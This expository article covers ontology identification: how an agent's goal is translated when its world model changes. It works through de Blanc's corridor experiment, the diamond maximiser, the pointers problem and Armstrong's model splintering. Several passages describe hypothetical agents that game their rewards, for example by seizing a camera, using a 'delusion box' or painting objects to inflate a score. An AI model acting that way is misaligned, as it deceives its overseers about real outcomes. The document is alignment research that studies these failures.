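# Finding a goal's referent in a new world model by matching structure

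## Why a goal can lose its meaning when the world model changes

An artificial agent that plans ahead needs a world model, which represents its surroundings as a set of states, objects or variables and includes rules for predicting what happens next. Computer scientists also call this the agent's ontology. Programmers usually write the agent's goal in the terms of the world model it has at the time. If the agent later learns more and replaces that model, the goal will still be written in the old terms, which the new model may not contain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this problem an ontological crisis.

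Ontology identification is the problem of finding what the old goal refers to in the new model. A tutorial on the problem includes in its definition that the model changes in ways nobody foresaw during development. This makes the problem hard because the programmers cannot write the translation from the old model to the new one in advance. One family of proposals looks for the translation in the structure of the two models, meaning how their parts relate to one another, regardless of what the parts are called.

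### The diamond maximiser

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a site that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. In the example, an agent with unlimited computing power has the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is much easier to define precisely than one involving happiness or fairness, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms.

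Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their agent represents each atom as a token with a type number, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is type 6. The goal is a short program that counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

Then experiments reveal the atomic nucleus. A person who wanted diamonds would simply decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The Arbital page calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. If an agent adopts the nuclear model without such a formula, its counting program finds no type-6 objects and returns zero whatever the agent does.

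If the designers allow the agent only hypotheses built from classical atoms, the simplest one that still fits the experiments is that an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer. It would behave exactly like an agent that believed in quarks but did not care about anything made of them.

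According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably meet this problem long before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Rebinding the goal to the new model can also raise questions that the old goal never had to settle. For example, once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but weighs more, counts as carbon.

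A commenter on the Arbital page argued that the whole difficulty is an artefact of the toy example. Nobody would hand-code "diamond" into a serious system, and whatever process taught the agent the concept could teach it again under the new physics. This is a good reason not to expect the failure in exactly the form above. But the learning process would then have to solve the problem, and it would still be unclear what the relearned concept refers to and how anyone would check. The same commenter granted that getting agents to care about things in the real world looked like a real problem.

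### Translating a goal

De Blanc's notation makes the task precise. Write O₀ for the states of the old model and O₁ for the states of the new one. The goal is a utility function U: O₀ → ℝ, which gives every old state a number. The agent now plans over new states, and U does not accept those. So de Blanc looks for a function φ: O₁ → O₀ that takes each new state to the old state it stands for. A map of this kind, which tells which states or variables of one world model stand for which of another, is a correspondence. Chaining the two functions gives

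(U∘φ)(s) = U(φ(s)),

which means translate first, then score. The result is the transferred goal. The map runs from new to old because the agent holds a new state and needs a number for it.

De Blanc also lets φ hedge. It may send a new state s to a probability distribution over old states, and the transferred goal is then the average

Σ φ(s₀ | s) · U(s₀), summed over the old states s₀.

If a new state translates to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to an old state worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state scores 0.7.

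Changing φ alone changes the agent's goal, without changing U or making the agent less competent. For example, if φ translates nuclei with fourteen protons as "carbon", the diamond maximiser fills the universe with silicon crystals.

The same construction, a map followed by a score, appears in current work on human feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's ontology as a function that takes a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) and returns the strengths of the features that matter to that person. The trajectory's value is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. The paper also defines ontology translations, which are linear maps from one model's set of features to another's. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) draws on Husserl and Heidegger to argue that human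 and AI pictures of what exists do not automatically match.

### Why not score the sensor readings?

An easy way to keep a goal from losing its meaning is to define it over the agent's inputs, which stay the same however the agent explains them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. A reward of 1 is still a reward of 1 when the agent's model changes from atomic physics to quantum physics.

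De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and it comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. Arbital makes the same point with the webcam. An agent that wants pictures of diamonds can take control of the camera and show itself those pictures.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reviews a more formal version by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They offer the agent a "delusion box", a device that rewrites its observations before they reach it. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists, so it is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), where r is the average reward the agent earns without the box and is less than 1. If r is 0.5 and P is 0.9, using the box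 is worth at least 0.9 and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.55. Exploration can push P arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent eventually chooses the box. The arithmetic appears sound, though Hibbard notes that the arguments fall short of complete proofs.

To remedy this, Hibbard has the agent learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. In one of his examples, the environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent's sensors show two of them. The goal is to match an action to "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent also has a switch that overwrites its own sensor readings. Hibbard proves that the agent does not use the switch, because overwriting the readings would spoil its estimate of the unobserved variable.

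But the goal now contains a description, and something in the learned model has to fit it. Hibbard acknowledges that the description might fit no variable, or several. Anyone who gives up sensor goals to avoid self-delusion therefore faces the problem of ontology identification again.

### Goals that depend on unobserved things

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how human values raise a sharper form of this problem. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. For example, people want a stranger to actually be happy, not just to smile convincingly. But "happiness" and "stranger" are parts of a human world model, and another mind may predict the world very well without them. Some latent variables may match nothing real, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers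 problem is to say which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do, and what "correspond" means. An AI that tries to help by planning with the human's model inherits that model's errors, but if it plans with its own better model, the inputs to the human's values may not be defined there.

Demski (2021), *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, while many psychologists regard it as a cluster of phenomena that reinforce each other. An AI might track every phenomenon in the cluster but have no variable for the whole. It should be better placed than anyone to help, but a goal of reducing depression would refer to nothing in its model. Convincing people that their depression has gone would be the wrong way to pursue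 that goal.

### Three kinds of model change

These examples do not all pose the same difficulty. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification" covers several problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods.

Sometimes the new model describes the same things in finer detail, as when heat turns out to be the motion of molecules. Most of the translation then comes from a bridge law, a statement that ties a term of one theory to a term of the other, and Pärnpuu counts such cases as the easiest. They get harder when one old term covers many different arrangements in the new model. Pain goes with one physical state in a human and another in a chimpanzee, and blue eyes can come from different combinations of genes. A correspondence can map many new states to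 one old state, but it is hard to know which ones belong together. An agent that has heard of only one relevant gene will not notice that this question is open.

Other changes add new features without changing the level of detail. Pärnpuu imagines a language program that has only dealt with letters and then discovers punctuation. "You know what this is" and "You know what, this is…" contain the same letters but mean different things. A correspondence that deletes the commas gives a well-defined but bad goal, so the program should take punctuation into account. An agent that runs errands in a city and then learns astronomy should do the opposite and ignore what it has learned, because driving one person to the office would count for almost nothing when weighed against the whole cosmos. Pärnpuu uses the original intent behind the goal to decide which response is right. Stuart Armstrong's term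 "model splintering" covers changes like these, which leave a goal with several natural continuations that disagree.

The hardest changes replace the model's basic terms. Newton and Einstein both write about mass, but Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in holding that no logical relation connects the two concepts, only the observations that both theories explain. In the extreme case, nothing in the new model corresponds to the old term. Demski extends the ghost example to a person whose only reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives is to please ancestral ghosts. When this person learns that the ghosts don't exist, should they keep the values and drop the explanation, drop everything the ghosts supported, or sort through it piece by piece? A good translation may not exist, and Demski would rather have the procedure fail gracefully than return the best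 of several bad translations.

Pärnpuu bases the ranking on examples, not on a measure of difficulty, and accepts that most real cases mix several kinds. The diamond maximiser is a mixed case because "six protons" is a bridge law, neutrons are a new feature that raises the question of whether carbon-14 counts, and quantum fields replace particles as the basic stuff. The distinction is still worth keeping because a method that works for cases like heat may not work for cases like ghosts.

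### Looking for the same role

A general method can use the relations inside each model, which are more likely than names to survive the change because both models describe the same world. Names don't help, because "type 6" was a convention of the old program and the new model might give carbon any number. The relations make up a model's structure, and they include which state follows which, which variable depends on which and with what probability. De Blanc requires that the structure of the two models determine φ and that the labels on the states be irrelevant. The method is to find the part of the new model that plays the role the old part played.

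For diamond, Arbital sketches a search for things that contain six each of three kinds of smaller things and bond to four of their own kind in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat the search after every change of model without knowing in advance where carbon would appear. The description needs enough structure to exclude other materials. Silicon atoms in a crystal also bond to four of their own kind in a tetrahedron, and only the count of six excludes them.

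Extra detail does not always help. Suppose a will leaves a house to Ana. The lawyer has an old family tree with readable names and a newer copy in a script the lawyer cannot read, and both record only who is whose parent. Most entries are easy to match by their position, but Ana has a brother, Ben, and neither of them has children. Swapping the two would leave every line on the tree unchanged, so the lawyer cannot tell from the new copy which of them is Ana. A rearrangement that leaves all the relations unchanged is called a symmetry.

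The lawyer can read the new tree in two ways that fit equally well, because swapping Ana and Ben leaves the parent-child lines unchanged. The intended correspondence keeps the goal pointed at what its author meant. The other is a spurious correspondence, which meets the matching criterion and fits all the data but links the goal to the wrong thing, so the house goes to Ben. Checking the parent-child lines more carefully will never reveal the error. The lawyer needs an anchor, an element known in advance to mean the same in both trees, such as a photograph of Ana beside her entry in each. A photograph of the grandmother would also be an anchor, but it wouldn't help here, because the swap leaves her where she was.

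For an artificial agent, the obvious fixed points for matching the old model to the new one are its sensor readings and its actions, and de Blanc assumes that both keep their meaning when the model changes. Sensor readings make a poor goal, but they can still determine which parts of the two models correspond, as long as the readings differ between the things the agent must tell apart to pursue its goal.

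## Matching two models by their dynamics in de Blanc's corridor

De Blanc also proposed a way to compute φ and tried it on a very small world. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

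De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should still go to the right end. A less natural but possible answer is that it should stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer looks wrong, so the example is a clear test for a method of finding φ.

### The corridor as a set of matrices

De Blanc works with finite state models. A model of this kind has a finite list of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. The current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state, and each state fixes the probabilities of what the sensors show. The model stores all this in matrices. For each action x there is a transition matrix Tˣ, whose column j lists the chances of each next state for an agent that starts in state j. An output matrix A has a column for each state and a row for each sensor reading. In the old corridor, the matrix for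 moving right and the output matrix are:

```
        0 0 0 0                1 0 0 0   left end
T₀ᴿ  =  1 0 0 0        A₀  =   0 1 1 0   neither
        0 1 0 0                0 0 0 1   right end
        0 0 1 1
```

The third column of T₀ᴿ has its 1 in row four because moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. The last column also has its 1 in row four because the wall keeps the agent in cell 4 when it tries to move right. Cells 2 and 3 give the same sensor readings and differ only in what happens when the agent moves. The new corridor has one more cell, and its matrices follow the same pattern.

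The correspondence φ is then also a matrix, with a column for each new state and a row for each old one. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on structure and to meet two more conditions. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the states of one turns it into the other, φ should be such a renaming, or isomorphism. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

Only near-isomorphism is useful in practice, since an agent has no reason to replace a model with an identical one. De Blanc expects near-isomorphism to be common because both models describe the same reality. That is reasonable when the old model's corridor is one cell too short, but much less so when the old model was badly wrong or when the two models are each accurate about different things.

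### Using each model to simulate the other

De Blanc's measure of "nearly" starts from bisimulation, an idea from theoretical computer science. David Park and Robin Milner developed it in the 1980s for checking computer systems, and Larsen and Skou extended it to systems that involve chance, according to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024). Two states are bisimilar if nothing an agent could do would ever reveal a difference between them. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) sets out the version for decision problems, in which every action must give the same immediate reward in both states and have the same chance of leading from either state into each group of bisimilar states. In the corridor, sensor readings take the place of rewards.

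*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a procedure by Givan, Dean and Greig for finding bisimilar states. It begins with every state in one group and keeps splitting groups whose members behave differently. If we pool all nine cells of the two corridors, the readings first split them into left ends, right ends and the rest. Further splitting separates every cell from every other. Even the two left ends are separated, because the agent needs three moves to get from one end to the other in the old corridor and four in the new. So exact bisimulation matches no cell in one corridor with any cell in the other, although the models differ by a single cell. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) points out that slight numerical changes to a model can produce vastly different groups, which is the usual reason for measuring how close two states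 are to being bisimilar.

De Blanc's own approximate version uses a second matrix, φ⁻¹, to translate old states into new ones. Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse of φ. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent can translate its new state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back. The product of these steps, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models' sensor predictions should also match.

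To measure how close a prediction comes, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true probability distribution over some outcomes and q is an approximation to it, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite when the approximation gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen. Its value depends on which distribution is treated as the true one. With natural logarithms, approximating a fair coin as one that lands heads 90% of the time gives a divergence of 0.51, while approximating that biased coin as fair gives 0.37. When the true outcome is certain, as in the corridor, the divergence is log(1/q), where q is the probability the approximation gave to that outcome.

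For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns and treats each model's own matrix as the truth. The method then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sensor terms in the paper's formula contain φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹, which are undefined because the matrix dimensions don't match. In the corridor, φ⁻¹ has four columns but A₀ has three rows. The formula above instead follows the paper's prose, which compares A₁ with A₀φ and A₀ with A₁φ⁻¹. The dimensions match in both comparisons.

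### What the search found

De Blanc minimised the cost by hill-climbing, which starts from random matrices and keeps making small changes that lower the cost until none does. The search stopped at several different local optima, places where every small change makes matters worse although a better solution may exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
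|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old cell 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old cell 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old cell 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old cell 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matching maps each end of the new corridor to the corresponding end of the old one and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The original goal gave old cell 4 a value of 1 and every other cell 0, so the transferred goal is the bottom row of the table. New cell 5 scores 1 and every other cell scores 0, which is the answer de Blanc wanted.

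The match is still far from perfect. Suppose the agent is in new cell 4 and moves left, which takes it to new cell 3. To predict this with the old model, we use φ to translate new cell 4 to old cell 3. Moving left from there leads to old cell 2, which φ⁻¹ translates to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability only 0.270. Since new cell 3 is the correct outcome, this adds log(1/0.270), or about 1.31, to the cost.

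The right end is also the easiest goal to transfer, because no other cell shares its sensor reading. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the transferred goal would be the third row of the table, where φ gives new cell 4 a score of 1 and new cell 3 a score of 0.496. Both score well because old cell 3 was third from the left and second from the right, and in the new corridor those positions belong to cell 3 and cell 4 respectively.

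The agent could only meet or miss its original goal, but it can half meet the translated one. It will still head for new cell 4 if it can get there. But if the way there is risky, it will value staying in new cell 3 about as much as a coin toss between new cell 4 and a cell worth nothing. The programmers never asked for that trade. The figure of 0.496 measures how ambiguous the translation is, but the averaging formula uses it as an amount of success. It isn't the chance that the agent is in old cell 3, since the agent no longer believes that cell exists.

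A φ without any blending can also distort goals. Suppose the old model is a line of ten positions, the goal is to get as far along it as possible, and a new model divides each position into ten. If φ sends each block of ten to the old position it came from, the transferred goal increases only when the agent moves into the next block. The agent gains nothing by moving forward within a block, although its programmers presumably wanted every step forward to count. Blending near the edges of the blocks would make the increases more gradual, but de Blanc's cost doesn't take the smoothness of the goal into account.

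Small distortions of a goal may be worse than large ones. Pärnpuu reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking, in which the most dangerous outcome of an ontological crisis is a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added. A completely scrambled goal that the agent cannot influence ranks as far less dangerous.

De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, so translating a state there and back nearly recovers it. This is a fair description of φφ⁻¹, which starts in the old corridor and returns each of the two middle cells to itself with probability about 0.85. (One entry in the paper's version of this matrix, 0.137, should be 0.001.) But it overstates how close φ⁻¹φ is to the identity. The middle cell of the new corridor comes back as itself with probability 0.276, and is more likely to come back as new cell 2 (0.360) or new cell 4 (0.355).

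Better optimisation could not remove this loss, because the five new cells are mapped to four cells and back. The two products, φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ, have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The diagonal of φφ⁻¹ has four entries, none greater than 1, so the chances of recovering the five new cells cannot add up to more than 4. In de Blanc's solution they add up to about 3.7.

### The corridor in a mirror

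The corridor looks the same from either end, apart from its labels. Did the method find the right end from the structure of the two models, or from the labels their actions and readings share?

We can test this by reversing the order of the rows in φ and of the columns in φ⁻¹. The reversed map sends new cell 5 to old cell 1 and new cell 1 to old cell 4. This correspondence is spurious because it moves the goal to the left end of the corridor. The test is whether the cost excludes it.

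Suppose first that only the actions keep their labels, and the search may pair the two models' sensor readings in any way. An agent that moves left from new cell 5 arrives in new cell 4. The reversed map translates new cell 5 to old cell 1, where an agent moving left hits the wall, so it predicts that the agent will stay in new cell 5. The map assigns the true outcome a probability of zero, so its penalty is infinite.

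Fixing only the readings at the ends rules out the reversed map just as well. In new cell 5 the sensors show "right end", but the reversed map predicts "left end", so the cost is again infinite. Fixing only the reading "neither" would not help, because reversing the corridor leaves the middle cells in the middle. The grandmother's photograph likewise did not help the lawyer tell Ana from Ben.

If neither set of labels is fixed, the reversed map fits exactly as well as the original. Reversing the old corridor turns T₀ᴸ into T₀ᴿ and T₀ᴿ into T₀ᴸ, and swaps the top and bottom rows of A₀. If the search may pair the old "left" with the new "right", and the old "left end" with the new "right end", every term in the objective for the original map reappears in the objective for the reversed one. More runs would not distinguish the two maps, so the random starting point would decide which end of the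 corridor the agent walks to.

In this situation, de Blanc's requirements also contradict each other. An isomorphism between two identical, unlabelled four-cell corridors must either keep the order of the cells or reverse it. Nothing in the structure favours one over the other, so a φ that depends on structure alone has to treat them equally. It can only do so by sending each end to each end of the other corridor with probability ½, which is not an isomorphism. An agent with that φ would give the two ends the same score.

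The method therefore relies on anchors, even though it starts by requiring that only structure count. De Blanc's wording allows this because it discards only the labels on states and keeps those on actions and readings. The corridor illustrates a general argument in philosophy that structure alone doesn't determine what a term refers to.

Fixing the actions and readings is not always enough to identify the correct φ, either. Suppose both models include a coin under a cup at one end of the corridor, and the agent can neither see nor turn the coin. Swapping heads with tails then changes none of the transition or output matrices in either model. If the goal is for the coin to lie heads up, a φ that translates heads as tails fits exactly as well as the correct one.

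Something like the mirror image turned up in an experiment by Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021). In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, they trained simulated bodies to imitate other bodies with different joints and movements. Without using shared labels, their method pairs points in the expert's behaviour with points in the learner's so that distances between points in one match distances between their partners in the other. Rotations and reflections do not change distances, so the paper's theorem guarantees an optimal policy only up to such a transformation.

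This was enough in a maze that the researchers had reflected, because every transformed version of the best route was also a best route. In a harder test, a two-legged walker learned from one demonstration of a running cheetah. It learned to move forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed. Fickinger and colleagues had expected this, and they note that running several seeds will produce the right policy. But someone then has to recognise that policy, which requires knowing which way is forwards. The researchers could see that from the simulation, but an agent translating its own goal would need an anchor.

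Their distance ignores the order in which things happen, so it uses less structure than de Blanc's cost function. Taking order into account might not have fixed the problem, because in the corridor without labels, de Blanc's cost function includes all the dynamics and still gives a matching and its left-right mirror image the same value.

### Limits and later work

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that the paper aims to open the problem rather than close it. The method applies only to finite state models and becomes too slow for large ones. The corridor needs 40 numbers for φ and φ⁻¹ together. A model with twenty true-or-false variables has about a million states, so φ alone would need about a trillion numbers to map one such model to another. De Blanc also leaves open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or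 motors change. New sensors and motors would be a serious difficulty because they would remove the anchors that rule out the mirror image.

In practice, de Blanc expects an agent to have many candidate models from a family that the programmers specify. The programmers would write the goal for one model, and the method would translate it for all the others before anyone switched the agent on. This would avoid a crisis while the agent was working, but only if the family included the model the agent eventually needed.

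A different objection is that the agent should rarely have to search for φ, because whatever leads it to adopt a new model will usually also show how that model relates to the old one. A physicist who accepts special relativity also learns how to convert the old velocities into the new ones. This seems right for many scientific discoveries, but less so when an agent retrains from scratch and gets a model that predicts better, with no recorded connection to the old one.

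Later authors have mostly cited the paper for the problem it describes rather than for its algorithm. Pärnpuu credits de Blanc as the first to define the problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the paper as further motivation for explicit mechanisms to handle changes of ontology, but does not discuss its algorithm. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because the choice of ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems.

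Another commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. This is partly answered by the symmetry of the sum he minimises, since exchanging the two models only reorders its terms. The asymmetry within each term is also useful, because it heavily penalises a translation that rules out what actually happens. But de Blanc doesn't argue that this measure is better than others, and a different one might have produced a different φ.

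More recent work makes it possible to check. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state s of one model and a state s′ of another:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W₁(P₁(·|s, a), P₂(·|s′, a); d) }.

Here R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the two models, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later differences count for less. Turning one distribution over next states into the other requires moving probability between states, and W₁ is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance between the two states. The distance appears on both sides of the formula, but starting from zero and applying the formula repeatedly always leads to the same answer, with no local optima to get stuck in.

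Tao and colleagues use the distance to bound how much an agent can lose when it carries a policy over from one model to another, and they assume that the rewards in both models are known. An agent in an ontological crisis is still trying to find the rewards in its new model, but it can compare sensor readings instead, counting 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. With γ = ½, each new end cell is 1/6 away from the matching old end cell. New cell 2 is closest to old cell 2 and new cell 4 to old cell 3, both at a distance of 1/3. New cell 3 is 2/3 away from both old cell 2 and old cell 3. Matching each new cell to its nearest old one therefore gives de Blanc's φ again, with a tie for new cell 3, where the hill-climbing search found 0.503 and 0.496. At least in the corridor, the result does not depend on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

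Matching by dynamics still depends on the anchors. The formula compares what the same action does in both models, and someone has to know which readings count as equal. The faster algorithm that Calo and colleagues developed for such distances, in systems without actions, likewise requires a cost for pairing each state of one model with each state of the other. If the corridor's actions and readings lose their labels, the reversed map gives exactly the same distances as the unreversed one.

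## Armstrong's model splintering and the many readings of one goal

De Blanc's method compares two finite lists of states that share the same actions and sensors. Many real changes of theory don't fit that format. Newtonian mechanics uses continuous time, and general relativity combines time and space in a single geometry. Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a sequence of forum posts that began in 2020, describes models loosely enough to cover all of these. De Blanc looked for the best translation of a goal, while Armstrong wants an agent to notice when a goal has several good translations that disagree.

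Armstrong studies the step from one imperfect model to the next because he thinks theories of ideal agents leave it out. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it just raises the probability of some programs and lowers that of others, as it does after every observation. In hindsight, a statistician could describe the change as an ordinary update, but only by including a feature from the start that nobody had thought of at the time.

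### Features, environments and probabilities

A model in this formalism is a triple, M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values, such as "temperature" and the positive numbers. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model should work. Newtonian mechanics, for example, should work where speeds and gravitational fields are low enough for relativity to make little difference. Q gives the probability of some facts given others, written Q(E₁ | E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are sets of environments. Q can be used to forecast the next moment, or to calculate a gas's temperature from its pressure and volume.

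Feature names mean nothing by themselves. The temperature of a room and the frequency of a light both range over the positive numbers, so without their names they are the same feature. Armstrong expects Q to distinguish them. If Q contains the ideal gas law, for example, then four of the features are related in a particular way, whatever they are called. With a rich enough set of features, he writes, this goes "a lot of the way towards semantics". De Blanc relied on the same idea when he matched corridors by their transitions.

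One of Armstrong's examples shows which features Q can identify without their names. Pressure P and volume V are whole numbers from 1 to 4, all sixteen combinations are equally likely, and the temperature is T = PV. If we delete the names, we can still find the temperature, because it takes nine different values and the other two features take four each. But we can't tell pressure from volume, since swapping them leaves every probability unchanged. A goal of keeping the pressure low therefore has a spurious reading, which is to keep the volume small. A pressure gauge that kept its meaning would be an anchor and would let us tell the two apart. A better theory of gases would not, even if pressure and volume had different roles in it, because the goal comes from the old model, where they are interchangeable.

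### A refinement that does no harm

A refinement of M is a new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} that covers every environment of M and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong leaves the standard open. The two models are joined by a map q, which takes a subset E*₀ of the new environments onto the whole of E. This is a correspondence, and like de Blanc's φ it runs from new to old. To compare the models' predictions, we express the new probabilities in old terms:

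Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments that q sends into E₁. The model M* is a refinement if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q.

The ideal gas law, for example, has the features pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance. The more accurate van der Waals equation also includes the volume that a mole of the gas's own molecules takes up, which varies from gas to gas. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure is one environment in the old model but several in the new one, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. The map q drops the extra feature and sends them all back to the one environment in the old model.

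A goal crosses by the same route. If R is a reward on the old model, a refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new one that satisfies

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

On E*₀ this is the transferred goal. A heating system rewarded for keeping a gas at 20 degrees can continue to earn that reward under the new theory, because the new model still has a temperature and q ignores the difference between nitrogen and oxygen.

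However, the equation applies only on E*₀. If a new environment has no counterpart in the old model, R* can give it any score and still be a refactoring. This freedom never appears in the corridor, because de Blanc's φ translates every new state, but it is the main problem for Armstrong. The goal survives the change if all the natural ways of extending the reward agree; otherwise, the refinement splinters the reward.

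### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong borrows his main example from Yudkowsky, in which a factory handles two kinds of object. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow in the dark. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow.

Suppose a supervisor who thinks only about colour rewards an AI for each red object. The AI also notices texture, shape and glow. Let *red*, *smooth*, *cube* and *dark* each equal 1 for an object with that property and 0 for an object without it. An ordinary rube scores 1 on all four and an ordinary blegg scores 0 on all four, so any weighted sum fits the supervisor's reward perfectly as long as the weights add up to 1. One example is

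*cube* + 0.5 *smooth* + 0.5 *dark* − *red*.

The table compares this mixture with three simpler readings.

| Object | *red* | *smooth* | *cube* | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary rube** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ordinary blegg** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Red, furred, dark cube** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Red, furred, glowing egg** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue, smooth, dark cube** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

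The mixture has the wrong sign on colour, the only property the supervisor cared about, and no number of ordinary rubes and bleggs will reveal the error. An AI that maximised the mixture could double its score by painting the rubes blue.

The wrong sign does no harm while the old correlations hold. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it infers from Q that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, so the expected score is still 1. But if the AI learns that a fraction p of red objects are furred, glowing eggs, the expected score falls to 1 − 2p, and the AI will treat redness as a bad sign once p exceeds 1/2.

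More detail doesn't always splinter a goal. If the AI learns to distinguish red from reddish-purple and blue from bluish-purple, the readings still agree, as long as every rube is on the red side and every blegg is on the blue side. The readings start to disagree when objects combine the properties in new ways.

### All red objects except this one

Adding a single furred rube (a red, furred, dark cube) to a factory with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs makes the number of red objects differ from the number of smooth objects. Under a strict definition, the goal has then splintered, even if the furred rube is extremely unlikely to turn up.

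An ordinary new rube causes the same problem. The rewards "count all red objects" and "count all red objects except this one" disagree about the new rube, but both are refactorings because they agree on everything the AI saw in training. Keeping the training objects for a few more seconds also causes the problem, since a reward could stop counting them at that moment. Armstrong compares this to the puzzle of "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It describes things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green".

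To avoid this, Armstrong counts only natural refactorings, which come close to R(q(e*)) on E*₀ and which someone could define simply from the new features. A refinement splinters the reward if two natural refactorings differ by more than some tolerance. He admits these terms are "weaselly" and suggests that "simply" might refer to algorithmic simplicity, measured roughly by the length of the shortest program that computes the reward.

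But program length depends on the features the model starts with. Armstrong gives the example of a new feature that could record either the temperature or how far it is from normal. A reward that is short when written with one may be longer when written with the other. If "red and not this object" were a basic feature, the odd reward would be short and the ordinary one long. So the definition rules out the spurious readings only if someone has already chosen sensible features.

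Sometimes the odd reading of a goal is the right one. A commenter imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The AI should sort every rube except the one on display, but if it preferred simple extensions, it would empty the case.

*Reward splintering for AI design*, a follow-up post, gives each reading a weight instead of a verdict. If R is the reward on the labelled training data, a candidate reward r gets the weight

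f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d is the distance between r and R on those data and c is the complexity of r. "All red objects except this one" fits the data perfectly, so only c counts against it. If the exception adds 10 to c, this reading gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of "all red objects". The post doesn't say how to measure complexity, so c inherits the problem with "simply".

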